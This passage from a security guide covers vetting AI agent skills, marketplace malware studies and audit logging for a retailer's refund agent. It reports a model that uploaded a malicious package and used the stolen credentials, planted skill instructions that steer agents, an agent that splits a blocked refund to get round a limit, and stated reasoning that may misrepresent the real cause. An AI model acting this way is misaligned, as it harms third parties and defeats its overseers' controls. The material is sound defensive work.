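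By default, if a scan reports a high or critical finding, DefenseClaw keeps the skill's files in quarantine, stops the agent from using the skill and refuses new installations of it. For medium and lower findings, it gives a warning but allows the skill. A strict policy also blocks medium findings, while a permissive one blocks only critical findings. DefenseClaw returns a separate result when a scan fails or no scanner is available, and the retailer should decide in advance what happens to a skill in that case.

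On its own severity scale, Snyk rates direct access to payment systems as a medium risk, even when nothing suggests bad intent. A returns skill that issues refunds would probably get this rating because it needs that access. If the retailer blocked all medium findings, somebody would have to approve the skill by hand, but if it allowed them all, somebody would still have to read the warnings to notice one that mattered. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise marketplaces to hold skills with critical findings until a person has reviewed them.

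Staff can override DefenseClaw by adding a skill to a block list or an allow list with a reason. A block entry always takes precedence. Depending on the settings, an allow entry can exempt a skill from scanning or from the consequences of a scan, but it doesn't erase an existing scan result from the audit trail, according to Cisco's *Admission gate*. The command for allowing a skill takes only its name, so the retailer should check whether an approval also covers later, unreviewed versions.

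Pinning reduces this risk by fixing the exact version that an agent may load. *Snyk Skill Scanner*, the ClawHub marketplace's audit of a skill that runs Snyk's scanner, warns that the skill always fetches the latest release, so the code may differ from what somebody reviewed, and suggests pinning a trusted version. But a pinned package also misses security fixes until somebody updates it. Pinning a skill doesn't help if its instructions tell the agent to fetch new instructions from a website.

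The retailer therefore has to scan again whenever something changes. DefenseClaw watches the folders that contain skills and plug-ins and rescans new or modified files. The retailer should also occasionally rescan unchanged skills, because OSV or an antivirus company may since have listed one of their components as malicious.

Snyk's Agent Scan is designed to repeat such checks across many computers. It looks for the configuration files of well-known agents, then finds and scans their skills and tool servers. In background mode it does this at regular intervals and reports to a central service. An experimental version for whole organisations, described in Snyk's *Evo Agent Scan*, adds an approval status for each component and flags components that are not on the organisation's allow list. Agent Scan sends skills, tool names and tool descriptions to Snyk for analysis. The retailer might object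 to this if its own skills contain confidential rules for detecting refund fraud.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's packages and their versions. An AI bill of materials extends the idea to the parts of an agent. According to Cisco's *Features*, the list that DefenseClaw produces covers skills, plug-ins, tool servers, agents, tools, models and memory stores, and gives each item's block or allow status and the severity of its latest scan.

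The register shows who owns the refund agent and what it may do, while a bill of materials lists its components. If OSV adds a record of a malicious package in December, the retailer can search its bills of materials for the affected version, find that the refund agent's returns skill uses it, and look up the agent's owner in the register. Without bills of materials, staff would have to search every agent's files while the malicious code might still be running.

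DefenseClaw's seven categories don't include the ordinary packages that a skill's scripts use, so the retailer would also need a conventional software bill of materials. DefenseClaw compiles its list by querying OpenClaw, so agents built on other software may need a different tool. The retailer should also save dated copies of the list, so that an investigator can see which components the agent had when it issued a particular refund.

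### The scanner that ran a malicious package

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a cybersecurity test. The model was meant to work in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

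One of those systems was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware. Installing the package ran its hidden code, which sent the company's credentials to a collection point that Claude had set up. Anthropic added in a September reassessment that Claude then used the credentials to get further into the company's systems, including a database. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. PyPI's security systems removed the package.

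Running unknown code was part of the scanner's job, but it was so damaging because the code could reach working credentials. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic Incident*, describes how StepSecurity, a company that also analyses packages for malware, tries to avoid this. It runs each package in a new environment, which it destroys afterwards. It keeps production passwords, customer data and access tokens out of that environment, and records every outbound connection, process and file that the package touches. If a package tries to steal credentials, the company gets a record of the attempt and loses nothing valuable. StepSecurity sells products based on these ideas, but the advice is sensible regardless.

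Some scans run third-party code just to read a description. Snyk's Agent Scan has to start a tool server on the local machine to find out which tools the server offers. Snyk warns users about this, shows them the exact command and asks for their consent. It recommends a sandbox for servers from untrusted sources. In an automated scan, nobody is there to answer the consent prompt, so the operator has to switch it off. Snyk advises doing so only after checking every server's commands.

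Attackers can also break in through a scanner. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that connects software to language models. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), they got the maintainer's PyPI credentials by first compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when building their software. The malicious versions were available for about three hours. The retailer should pin and check the versions of its scanners too, and run the scanners under accounts that can't issue refunds or publish software.

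## What scans of public skill marketplaces have found

How carefully the retailer should vet marketplace skills depends partly on how many are harmful. Published figures range from well under 1% to more than a third, mostly because researchers counted different things and looked in different places.

The first large case came in early 2026 and involved OpenClaw, whose users get many of their skills from ClawHub. Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. *The Next AI Supply Chain Risk* (Janus and Simpson, 2026) reports that within half a year it had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of its popularity. Publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a file of instructions and a week-old GitHub account, according to Snyk (2026). Nobody reviewed skills before publication, and an installed skill had all the agent's permissions.

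Attackers soon exploited this. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese antivirus company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. On 31 January, seven attackers uploaded 386 more. The security company Koi disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc. The skills were disguised as tools such as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarisers and connections to Google's office software. Their documentation told users to first install another program, which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords, browser data, documents and cryptocurrency wallets.

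### How many malicious skills were on ClawHub

Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding, and the company attributed 335 of the malicious skills to a single campaign. By 16 February, Koi's count had more than doubled to 824, but the malicious share had fallen to about 8% because ClawHub had grown faster, to more than 10,700 skills.

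Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages, more than the 824 Koi counted eleven days later. Antiy included every malicious package that had ever appeared on ClawHub, even those the marketplace had since deleted. Most of the 1,184 were no longer among the 3,498 skills ClawHub listed after its clean-up, so dividing the first number by the second would give a misleading 34%.

Twelve accounts uploaded all 1,184 packages, and two of those accounts uploaded 1,067 (90%). The total therefore depends heavily on how researchers count near-identical copies.

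In the same week, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk confirmed only 76 malicious skills by hand. They had scanned 3,984 skills, mainly from a historical copy of ClawHub. They did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged, which explains part of the gap with Antiy's count. But the scanner reported a critical issue in only 534 skills, still less than half of Antiy's count. Snyk counted each skill once, however many versions it had, while Antiy may have counted versions separately. The two companies may also have had different copies of ClawHub's history.

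Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that Bitdefender, another security company, found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed from OpenClaw's first few weeks. Together, these counts show that ClawHub had at least several hundred malicious skills in early February, but not how many people the malware harmed. Antiy found 60 malicious packages from one account still available, downloaded 14,285 times in total, but to be infected, a user also had to follow the instructions and install the extra program.

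### Vulnerable, suspicious and malicious skills

A skill is malicious if its author meant it to do harm. An honest author can publish a vulnerable skill, such as one that exposes a password in its output. "Suspicious" usually means only that somebody should look more closely.

In announcing its ToxicSkills study, Snyk conflated skills that have security issues with skills that are malicious. The researchers found at least one security issue in 1,467 skills (36.8%). Snyk's headline described these as 1,467 malicious payloads and reported prompt injection in 36% of skills, but the body of the announcement gives 76 confirmed malicious payloads and a 2.6% detection rate for prompt injection on ClawHub. The announcement also reports that 10.9% of ClawHub skills contain passwords or keys, while the technical report gives 0.7%. Many of the 1,467 skills may not be malicious, since the scanner also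 flags skills just for reading outside web pages or having access to money.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, used an even broader definition. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two marketplaces that list skills from public code repositories. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared. Of the remaining 31,132 skills, 8,126 (26.1%) had at least one vulnerability.

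The researchers' scanner couldn't reliably distinguish deliberate malware from careless code or from features that could enable harm, so "vulnerability" covers all of these. A skill could count as vulnerable just because it didn't specify exact package versions. The scanner also flagged 67.4% of the security-testing skills in a smaller sample, though many such tools need to do dangerous things. Without that category, the overall figure would be 24.8%.

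To test the scanner, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. About 87% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable by the study's definition, and it caught about 83% of the vulnerable ones. The false alarms and misses roughly cancel out, so 26.1% may be a good estimate of the share of skills that are vulnerable. The researchers put the true share between 23% and 30%.

They also reported that 5.2% of skills had patterns strongly suggesting malicious intent. That figure is in doubt because a study of the same two marketplaces a month later, *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), confirmed only 157 malicious skills out of 98,380, or 0.16%. The two studies share several authors, including the first.

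Liu, Chen and colleagues first searched all the skills for patterns seen in known attacks, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake credentials as bait. In 762 cases they saw a warning sign, such as the skill sending the bait to an outside server. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and counted a skill as malicious only if both agreed. Of the 157 malicious skills, 85 came from one operation that impersonated well-known brands.

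The 0.16% is a minimum, since each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers rechecked a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks. If that sample is typical, they missed about 80 attacks in total, and the share rises to about 0.24%. Another 93% of the sample contained code that would run only under conditions the test never met. If all of that code were harmful, about 4% of the skills would be malicious. The true share of malicious skills could lie anywhere between those figures, or higher if the initial search missed many attacks.

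Lakera, which sells security software for AI systems, collected 4,310 ClawHub skills and linked 44 of them to ClawHavoc. It analysed only 221 skills in depth. Of these, 70.1% asked for broader access to online accounts than they needed, and 43.4% built commands in a way that could let an outsider insert their own. Lakera doesn't explain how it chose the 221. If it picked skills that already looked risky, both figures would be too high for ClawHub as a whole.

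### ESET's rates as an example

The largest study comes from the antivirus company ESET (2026), which analysed about 900,000 skills from popular repositories between March and May 2026. It classed about 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious. These are large numbers, but the rates are fairly low:

- suspicious: 25,000 ÷ 900,000 = 2.8%, or about 1 in 36
- malicious: 3,000 ÷ 900,000 = 0.33%, or about 1 in 300

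The rates were higher in March, when ESET had scanned about 60,000 skills and found around 10,000 suspicious (17%) and 600 malicious (1%). Over the next three months, the number of malicious skills found rose fivefold while their share fell by two-thirds. If the figures are running totals, about 0.29% of the skills added after the first 60,000 were malicious (2,400 of 840,000). ESET doesn't explain the fall, but it may have started with marketplaces already known for malware and then widened its search.

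ESET also uses "malicious" more broadly than Liu, Chen and colleagues do. It blocked one skill that evaluates videos with Google's Gemini model, using a key from the user's settings. ESET objected that the skill's authors could later change the instructions to send themselves the key. Liu, Chen and colleagues required evidence of intentional abuse, so they would probably not have counted this skill as malicious. ESET also counted some tools for simulated attacks as malicious, although it acknowledges that security staff have legitimate uses for them.

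### Why the figures differ so much

The table puts the main results side by side. Koc and colleagues supply the last two rows, which come from ClawHub's own automated review.

| Source | Date of data | Skills examined | What was counted | Result | Confirmed by people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious | 341 (12%) | Yes, all |
| Koi | 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | Malicious | 824 (about 8%) | Not stated for the additions |
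| Antiy | 5 February 2026 | All that had ever been on ClawHub | Malicious packages | 1,184 (no total given) | Not stated |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February 2026 | 3,984, mainly from ClawHub | Malicious | 76 (1.9%) | Yes, all |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February 2026 | The same 3,984 | At least one critical issue | 534 (13.4%) | Only in part |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February 2026 | The same 3,984 | At least one issue | 1,467 (36.8%) | Only in part |
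| Lakera | 2026 | 4,310 on ClawHub | Linked to ClawHavoc | 44 (1.0%) | Not stated |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | December 2025 | 31,132 on two other marketplaces | Vulnerable, in a broad sense | 8,126 (26.1%) | No, but people tested the scanner on 200 |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 on the same two marketplaces | Malicious | 157 (0.16%) | Yes, all |
| ESET | March to May 2026 | About 900,000 from several repositories | Suspicious | 25,000 (2.8%) | Not stated |
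| ESET | March to May 2026 | The same 900,000 | Malicious | Over 3,000 (0.33%) | Not stated |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May 2026 | 67,453 on ClawHub | Suspicious | 25,504 (37.8%) | No |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May 2026 | The same 67,453 | Malicious | 206 (0.3%) | No |

The share of ClawHub skills that could be reported as "flagged" depends heavily on the definition, even for the same skills on the same date. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and a set of pattern rules 6.6%. The AI model that weighed this evidence classed 37.8% as suspicious and 0.3% as malicious. Koc and colleagues warn against treating the model's verdicts as established fact, and they don't offer them as an estimate of how common malicious skills are.

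ClawHub labels a skill "suspicious" if a person should review it before trusting it, and the label covers unclear documentation and overly broad permissions. This helps to explain why ClawHub's figure is more than 13 times ESET's. Both organisations classed about 0.3% of skills as malicious, but the match may be a coincidence because they used different samples and definitions.

The timing of the scans also helps explain the difference. Koi found 12% during an attack, when a few accounts were flooding a small marketplace. The 0.3% comes from later, when ClawHub was much larger, had deleted many malicious skills and was blocking others.

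Koi, Antiy, Snyk, Lakera and ESET sell security products, and several promote their own skill scanner alongside their findings, so they have a commercial reason to publish alarming figures. Koc and one co-author work for the foundation behind OpenClaw, and the other four authors work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. The two studies led by Liu come mostly from universities, though Liu works for the security company Quantstamp. Both teams released their data. But those two studies produced the lowest figure in the table and one of the highest, so commercial interest can't be the main reason the figures differ.

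The rates for malicious skills are the most relevant to the retailer's risk of theft, and those based on human confirmation range from 0.16% to 12%. They don't measure the chance that a skill its staff install is malicious, because the studies count an unused skill the same as one with thousands of users, and staff don't choose skills at random. Attackers also try to attract particular users. Koi found 29 malicious skills whose names resembled that of ClawHub's own installation tool, to catch people who mistyped it. The risk is probably lower than average for an employee who carefully chooses a well-known skill, but it was much higher for one looking for a cryptocurrency tool in early February.

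### What the marketplaces changed

ClawHub first responded by letting users report skills and automatically hiding any skill that at least three people had reported. Antiy considered this necessary but far from sufficient, because a marketplace also needs automated analysis and a team to respond to reports. A reporting system also works only after several people have noticed a problem, possibly because the skill has already harmed them.

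Later in February, ClawHub began sending every published skill to VirusTotal. It approved skills that received a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned all active skills daily. In its announcement, OpenClaw cautioned that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe.

In June, ClawHub added NVIDIA's SkillSpector and moved its checks to before publication, according to OpenClaw. Each skill now has a Skill Card listing who published it, what it can do and what the scans found. ClawHub verifies this information itself instead of relying on the publisher's description. A SkillSpector warning alone doesn't block a skill. SkillSpector flagged almost half of the marketplace, so automatic blocking would have removed thousands of legitimate skills.

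Researchers have shown that malicious skills can evade scanners. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub that the marketplace had not blocked. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. One of the skills told agents to use its publisher's affiliate links whenever they recommended a financial product. A company's purchasing agent with a similar skill might choose suppliers that paid the skill's author. Janus and Simpson want marketplaces to check for this kind of manipulation as well as malware, and to review skills before publication, much as app stores do.

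The other two marketplaces also acted on reports, removing 147 of the 157 malicious skills within 30 days of hearing from Liu, Chen and colleagues.

Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't remove it from the computers of people who have installed it, and copies may remain on mirror sites. Koi offers a tool called Clawdex that compares an agent's installed skills with Koi's list of malicious ones. The retailer could check its bills of materials against such lists. It should be careful where it gets any scanning skill, because Koi found fake security scanners among the malicious skills on ClawHub. ESET also found genuine scanners that did little more than look up known threats, yet led agents to report with great confidence that a skill was safe.

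## What an action log has to contain

Some harmful skills will get past the scanners, and an agent with only safe skills can still exceed its authority. An investigator then depends on the action log, the time-ordered record of what agents did. Many programs log little except errors. AWS's guidance page *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* lists this as a common mistake, because nobody can reconstruct a sequence of events without the steps that succeeded. A log of errors alone would omit the $240 jacket refund, which went through without an error.

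### Events and fields

The table uses the jacket ticket again, but this time the retailer checks large refunds before the harness carries them out. For each kind of event, the table shows what an investigator would lose if the log left it out.

| Event | Entry for the jacket ticket | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run start | The refund agent, version 3.2, starts with four tools | Which abilities the agent had that day |
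| Instruction | The customer's message and the retailer's refund policy | Any planted text that changed the agent's behaviour |
| Handover | The triage agent passes the ticket to the refund agent | Who passed on the work, and with what limits |
| Tool call | The agent requests a $240 refund to the buyer's card | What the agent tried to do |
| Refusal | The harness stops the call because the limit is $100 | Attempts to exceed authority that failed |
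| Approval | A supervisor allows an exception for this order | The difference between an exception and a violation |
| Result | The payment system confirms the refund | Whether the action took effect |
| Error | The email service doesn't respond | Why the agent repeated a step |
| Run end | The agent finishes after 40 seconds | Whether the run finished or crashed |

A run with no end entry is worth investigating. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a log format, recommends that monitoring software detect such runs and add a closing record that marks them as failures.

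Every entry needs a time and the agent's identity, ideally the same identifier as in the register. It should also show whom the agent acted for. The refund agent acts for both the customer, who asked for the refund, and the head of customer service, who set the limit. An auditor needs to know both to judge whether the refund was authorised.

The entry for a tool call also needs the call's parameters, such as the order number, the amount and the recipient. The policy decision shows which rule or person allowed the call, and the outcome shows whether it succeeded, failed or never ran. A trace identifier links the entry to records of the same job in other systems.

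AWS recommends seven fields: time, trace identifier, agent identifier, session identifier, type of operation, rationale for the decision, and outcome. The list omits the action's parameters and the person the agent acted for. A log with only those seven fields could show that the refund agent issued a refund successfully, but it would show the $240 amount only if the agent mentioned it in its rationale.

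Parameters often contain personal data, which AWS wants software to remove before the log reaches storage. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the report of the Singapore meeting on AI safety, describe Google's view that logs are a target for attackers because they may hold sensitive parameters and user input. The retailer could leave the customer's name and card number out of the log but keep the order number, which an auditor with the right access can look up. If it also removed the order number, nobody could check who received the money.

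### How a trace identifier joins records

The jacket refund leaves records in the helpdesk, in the harnesses of two agents and in the payment system. Matching these records by time alone is unreliable, because clocks differ and the agents may handle many tickets at once. A more reliable way is to use a trace identifier, a code that the first system creates for the job and every later system copies into its own records. Software can pass the code along in the header of each web request.

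*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes an example log record for an agent that creates a calendar event for a user. The record has the trace identifier "trace-abc" and its own event identifier, "act-456". A parent identifier, "int-001", points to the user's request. The record names "agent-42" as the actor and "user-123" as the person it acted for. It also has a delegation chain, which lists everyone who passed on authority, from the user to the agent that acted.

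With records like these, an investigator could rebuild the history of the jacket refund in four steps:

1. Take the trace identifier from the payment system's entry for the refund.
2. Collect every record with that identifier from the helpdesk, the two harnesses and the payment system.
3. Follow the parent identifiers back from the refund, through the handover, to the customer's message.
4. Read the record of each handover, which gives the two agents, the permissions passed on and their expiry time, and check that the first agent had those permissions to give.

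The last step can reveal a problem even when every record is genuine. Kuehlewind and Birkholz offer their sample records only as illustrations, but the records share a trace identifier, so an auditor who found them in a real log would read them as a single run and want two things explained. The agent writes to the calendar at 10:00, but the user doesn't approve write access until 10:02. At 10:01 the agent gives a subagent permission to send email, although no record shows that the agent had that permission itself.

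A trace breaks when one system drops the identifier. If the payment company's interface has no place for it, the investigator has to match records by order number, amount and time. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that passing the identifier and the delegation chain to an outside service shows that service roughly how large the job is and who took part earlier. They suggest replacing the chain with a meaningless code before it leaves the organisation and keeping the key to the code inside.

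Sharif's draft has no identifier for a job that spans several agents. Each run has a session identifier, and an agent that splits its work into parallel paths must use a new one for each path. The parent's handover record must refer to the new session, but the draft doesn't define a field for that reference. Two companies could put it in different places, so software that links the sessions in one company's logs might fail on the other's.

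### A payment log, field by field

Sharif's draft includes a complete log for an agent that transfers £500 in just over a second. The agent checks the payment against sanctions lists before sending the money.

| Record | Time after start | Event | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | Run start | A request from another program as the trigger, a hash of the agent's settings, and three available tools |
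| 2 | 150 ms | Tool call | The sanctions-check tool, its web address, a hash of the parameters, and the login method |
| 3 | 295 ms | Tool response | The result "clear", the version of the sanctions list, and the hash and size of the response |
| 4 | 310 ms | Decision | "Approve" under payment policy 3.2, the model's name, an estimated cost of £500, and a hash of the reasoning |
| 5 | 320 ms | Tool call | The payment tool, a hash of the parameters, a duration of 890 ms, and a reference to record 4 |
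| 6 | 1,210 ms | Run end | The number of records, the total duration, and a hash that covers the whole run |

Each of the six records has its own identifier, an exact time, the agent's identifier and software version (2.1.0), and the same session identifier. The trust level is L2 on a scale from L0 to L4, which means that an outside authority issued the agent's identity. Each record after the first also has the identifier and hash of the one before it, which fix the order and make later changes detectable. A random number that the software uses only once helps to expose copied records. A field for the recording component shows that a gateway, not the agent, wrote the log.

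The phase field shows whether the gateway wrote a record before, during or after the action. Sharif added this field in August 2026 because, under the March version, a log written entirely after the actions could pass as evidence that a check came first. Record 4 is labelled "before", so it is evidence that the approval preceded the payment. A record written beforehand would also survive if the harness crashed halfway through the payment.

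The meaning of the outcome field depends on the phase. In record 4, the outcome "success" means only that the payment may go ahead, while in record 5, written afterwards, it means that the payment went through. An investigator who counted successes without checking the phase would count some actions twice.

The labels are only as reliable as the software that writes them. Record 2 also has the "before" label, yet it includes the 145 ms that the sanctions check took, which the software couldn't have known before the check ran. This is probably a mistake in the example, but in a real log it would be a reason to doubt the label.

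Record 4 gives the agent's confidence as 0.97, the risk as 0.12 and the number of alternatives it considered as two, but the draft doesn't specify how to calculate these figures. The policy reference is more useful, because an auditor can look up version 3.2 of the policy and check whether it allowed the payment.

An auditor couldn't tell from this log who received the money. For privacy, Sharif bars raw inputs and outputs from the records, so the parameters appear only as a hash. The £500 is visible only because record 4 includes an estimated cost. The log also has no response from the payment system and no field for the person the agent acted for. An organisation can keep the raw parameters in a separate system and check them against the hash. Without that system, a log of the jacket refund in this format might not show the $240.

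### Three places to record an action

The harness's log has the most context, because it can include the instructions, the customer's message, the reasoning, every tool call and every refusal. Only this log would show that the agent first asked for a $240 refund and then, after a refusal, tried three refunds of $80. But the harness can only record what passes through it, so if somebody steals the refund agent's credential and uses it from another computer, the log won't include those actions.

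The payment system would record refunds made with the stolen credential, because it records every refund, whoever requested it. Its log is the best evidence of the outcome. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want each service to record the request it received, not the agent's account of it. If the harness log lists 40 refunds for a day and the payment ledger lists 43, the retailer has to account for the other three. But the payment log doesn't show why the agent issued a refund, and it doesn't include calls that the harness blocks, because those never reach the payment system.

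The payment log is most useful when the agent has its own identity. Some agents can now prove their identity to outside services. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs each web request, so the receiving site can check that the request came from that agent.

Host logs record the programs that run on a computer and the files they open, while network logs record the connections between computers. These logs are useful when a tool call sets off activity that the harness doesn't record. For example, the harness may record only that the agent ran the returns skill's script for calculating refunds. The host log could show that the script started a second program, and the network log could show that this program contacted an unfamiliar server. Both can also record the activity of an agent whose harness keeps no log. However, they reveal little about what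 an action means. Encryption usually hides the contents of a connection, for example, so a $240 refund looks the same on the network as an $80 one.

| | Harness log | Log of the system acted on | Host and network logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and reasoning | Yes | No | No |
| Calls that the harness refused | Yes | No | No |
| What took effect in that system | Only as reported back | Yes | No |
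| Use of the credential outside the harness | No | Yes | Only on monitored machines and networks |
| Programs started by a script | Rarely | No | Yes |

It also matters who writes the log, because an agent that records its own actions could leave some out or change them. Sharif allows this only as a weaker option and recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, keep the log for agents with an identity from an outside authority. Independent records also have limits, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if the operators of all the systems collude.

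### What written reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they request a tool call, and this text can save an investigator hours. If the refund agent wrote "the customer says a supervisor approved this", the investigator knows to check whether a supervisor did. The reasoning may also mention a sentence in the ticket that looks like an attack, or a plan the agent considered and dropped, neither of which would appear among the tool calls.

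But the reasoning is also text the model generates, not a record of the process that produced the action. It may omit something that influenced the action, or give a plausible reason that had little effect. For example, the agent might write that the jacket qualified for an exception when it was actually following an instruction planted in the ticket. Some products also show only part of the reasoning, or none.

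The investigator can test the stated reason against other evidence. If the agent wrote that a supervisor had approved the refund, the approval should appear in the log under the supervisor's identity. If it doesn't, the agent's statement was false, but the missing entry doesn't show whether the agent made up the approval or repeated a customer's lie. An auditor can usually judge whether the refund was authorised without knowing which happened, by comparing the refund with the policy and the approvals.

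AWS recommends a field for the "decision rationale", but this shouldn't replace a field for the policy decision. The agent produces the rationale, while the software or person that checked the call should supply the policy decision. Sharif's format stores only a hash of the reasoning, so an investigator has to find the original text elsewhere.

### Competing formats

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording how software runs, has conventions for naming the steps of an agent's work. It calls the record of one operation a span. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span for starting an agent, which can include the agent's identifier, name and version, the model, and a conversation identifier. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers tool calls, with fields for the tool's name, the call's identifier and any error.

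These conventions were designed for monitoring, so some of the defaults are wrong for an audit. Tool parameters and results are opt-in, and software should not record prompts or model outputs unless the user chooses to. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere under separate access controls and putting a reference in the span. Operators may also keep only a sample of spans to save money. A sample is enough to measure the refund agent's speed, but it could easily miss the refund an auditor needs.

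OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Companies may have to rewrite searches that use the current field names.

The proposals from Sharif and from Kuehlewind and Birkholz are individual Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Neither is a standard. Sharif's current version is valid until 19 February 2027. Kuehlewind and Birkholz published theirs in May 2026, and it was due to expire on 19 November unless they renewed it.

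Sharif's draft defines a format in enough detail for a programmer to implement, and Sharif says that independent developers built working software on the first version. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft describes how records from users, agents and services should fit together, but its field names are placeholders. It handles authority better than Sharif's because it has separate records for handovers and for each change in an agent's permissions. An auditor could put those records in order and work out what the agent was allowed to do at 10:01.

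Microsoft and AWS customers already have audit records in the vendors' own formats. Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, logs people's interactions with the Copilot assistant and changes to agents made in Copilot Studio, a tool for building them. It also logs administrators' actions on agents, with no setup required. Microsoft cautions that one action in Copilot Studio can produce several events, so the event count can exceed the number of actions. The *Agent Audit Event Taxonomy Reference* (2026), a third-party guide, says that some of Microsoft's newer agent events are in preview and may change format.

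AWS splits agent logging between two services. CloudTrail records the calls that agents make to AWS's interfaces, such as a request to delete a server. AgentCore Observability records reasoning and tool calls, but automatically only for agents that run on AWS's agent hosting service. An investigator would often need both to trace what led up to a request that reached AWS.

| Format | Status | Tool parameters | Whom the agent acted for |
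|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | In development | Opt-in | No field in the tool-call span |
| Sharif | Individual draft, August 2026 | Hash only | No field |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Individual draft, May 2026 | Samples show the operation but not its details | "On behalf of" field and delegation chain |
| Microsoft Purview | In use | Copilot chat transcripts in a separate view | The signed-in user, if there is one |
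| AWS's recommended fields | Published guidance | Not listed | Not listed |

The retailer would probably have to combine formats and add fields. The largest gap the formats share is in recording whom an agent acted for. Kuehlewind and Birkholz note that the existing standard for passing trace identifiers between systems would also need extending to carry identity, delegation and authorisation.

### Gaps in vendors' logs

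A good format doesn't help if the vendor's software never writes the record. In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot that had let the assistant read and summarise files without recording it in the audit log. Microsoft classed the fault as "important" but did not give it a CVE number, the usual public identifier for a vulnerability, according to the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*.

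Microsoft also told the researcher who reported the fault that it did not plan to tell customers about it. Pistachio, the company that published the researcher's account, warned that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 might have an incomplete log. The problem may have lasted a long time, because according to heise online's *AI assistant*, another researcher had told a security conference a year earlier about errors in the logging of file access.

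The fix appears to have worked. TonyRedmond (2025), in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, reported that the records now listed the SharePoint files Copilot had used for its answers. But the fix applies only to new records, so someone investigating a leak from July 2025 can't conclude from a missing log entry that Copilot didn't access a file.

Copilot Studio had a different gap, in its logging of changes to agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), by Datadog Security Labs, whose parent company sells monitoring software, describes four kinds of event that Microsoft's documentation listed but that were missing from the logs in August and September 2025. These were changes to an agent's authentication, sharing settings and conversation logging, and the publication of a new version. Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent to outsiders without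 leaving a record.

Microsoft fixed all four by early October, and Datadog confirmed the fix. In November, the events for changes to authentication and changes to conversation logging were missing again. After Microsoft worked on another fix, one of the two appeared some of the time. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem, while Datadog still found both events unreliable.

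*Copilot Studio Auditing* (sachinajjaplar, 2026), a customer's forum post, supports Datadog's account. The customer changed an agent's authentication in a test, and the log recorded it as a changed icon. This is only one person's test, but a mislabelled event can do as much harm as a missing one, because a search for authentication changes won't find it.

Datadog Security Labs found the gap with a test that any customer could repeat. The researchers created an agent, changed its authentication and conversation-logging settings, shared it and published it. They then waited 24 hours for the log to catch up and compared its entries with the events in Microsoft's documentation. Two of the events disappeared from the log again after the fix, so the retailer would have reason to repeat the test regularly, especially after the vendor updates the product.

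Anthropic at first left Cowork, its agent for office work, out of its audit exports. As of March 2026, according to Anthropic's help page, Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. Anthropic told customers not to enable Cowork for regulated work if they needed an audit trail. Cowork kept its conversation history on each user's computer, where a central security team couldn't easily collect it. Customers could export tool activity through OpenTelemetry, but Anthropic cautioned that this didn't replace audit logging.

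Anthropic has since closed much of the gap for customers on its Enterprise plan. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces a beta that lets them retrieve a transcript of each session, with its prompts, responses and tool calls, along with the user's verified identity and the time. Customers on the cheaper Team plan still have only the OpenTelemetry export, which covers prompts, responses, tool use and errors.

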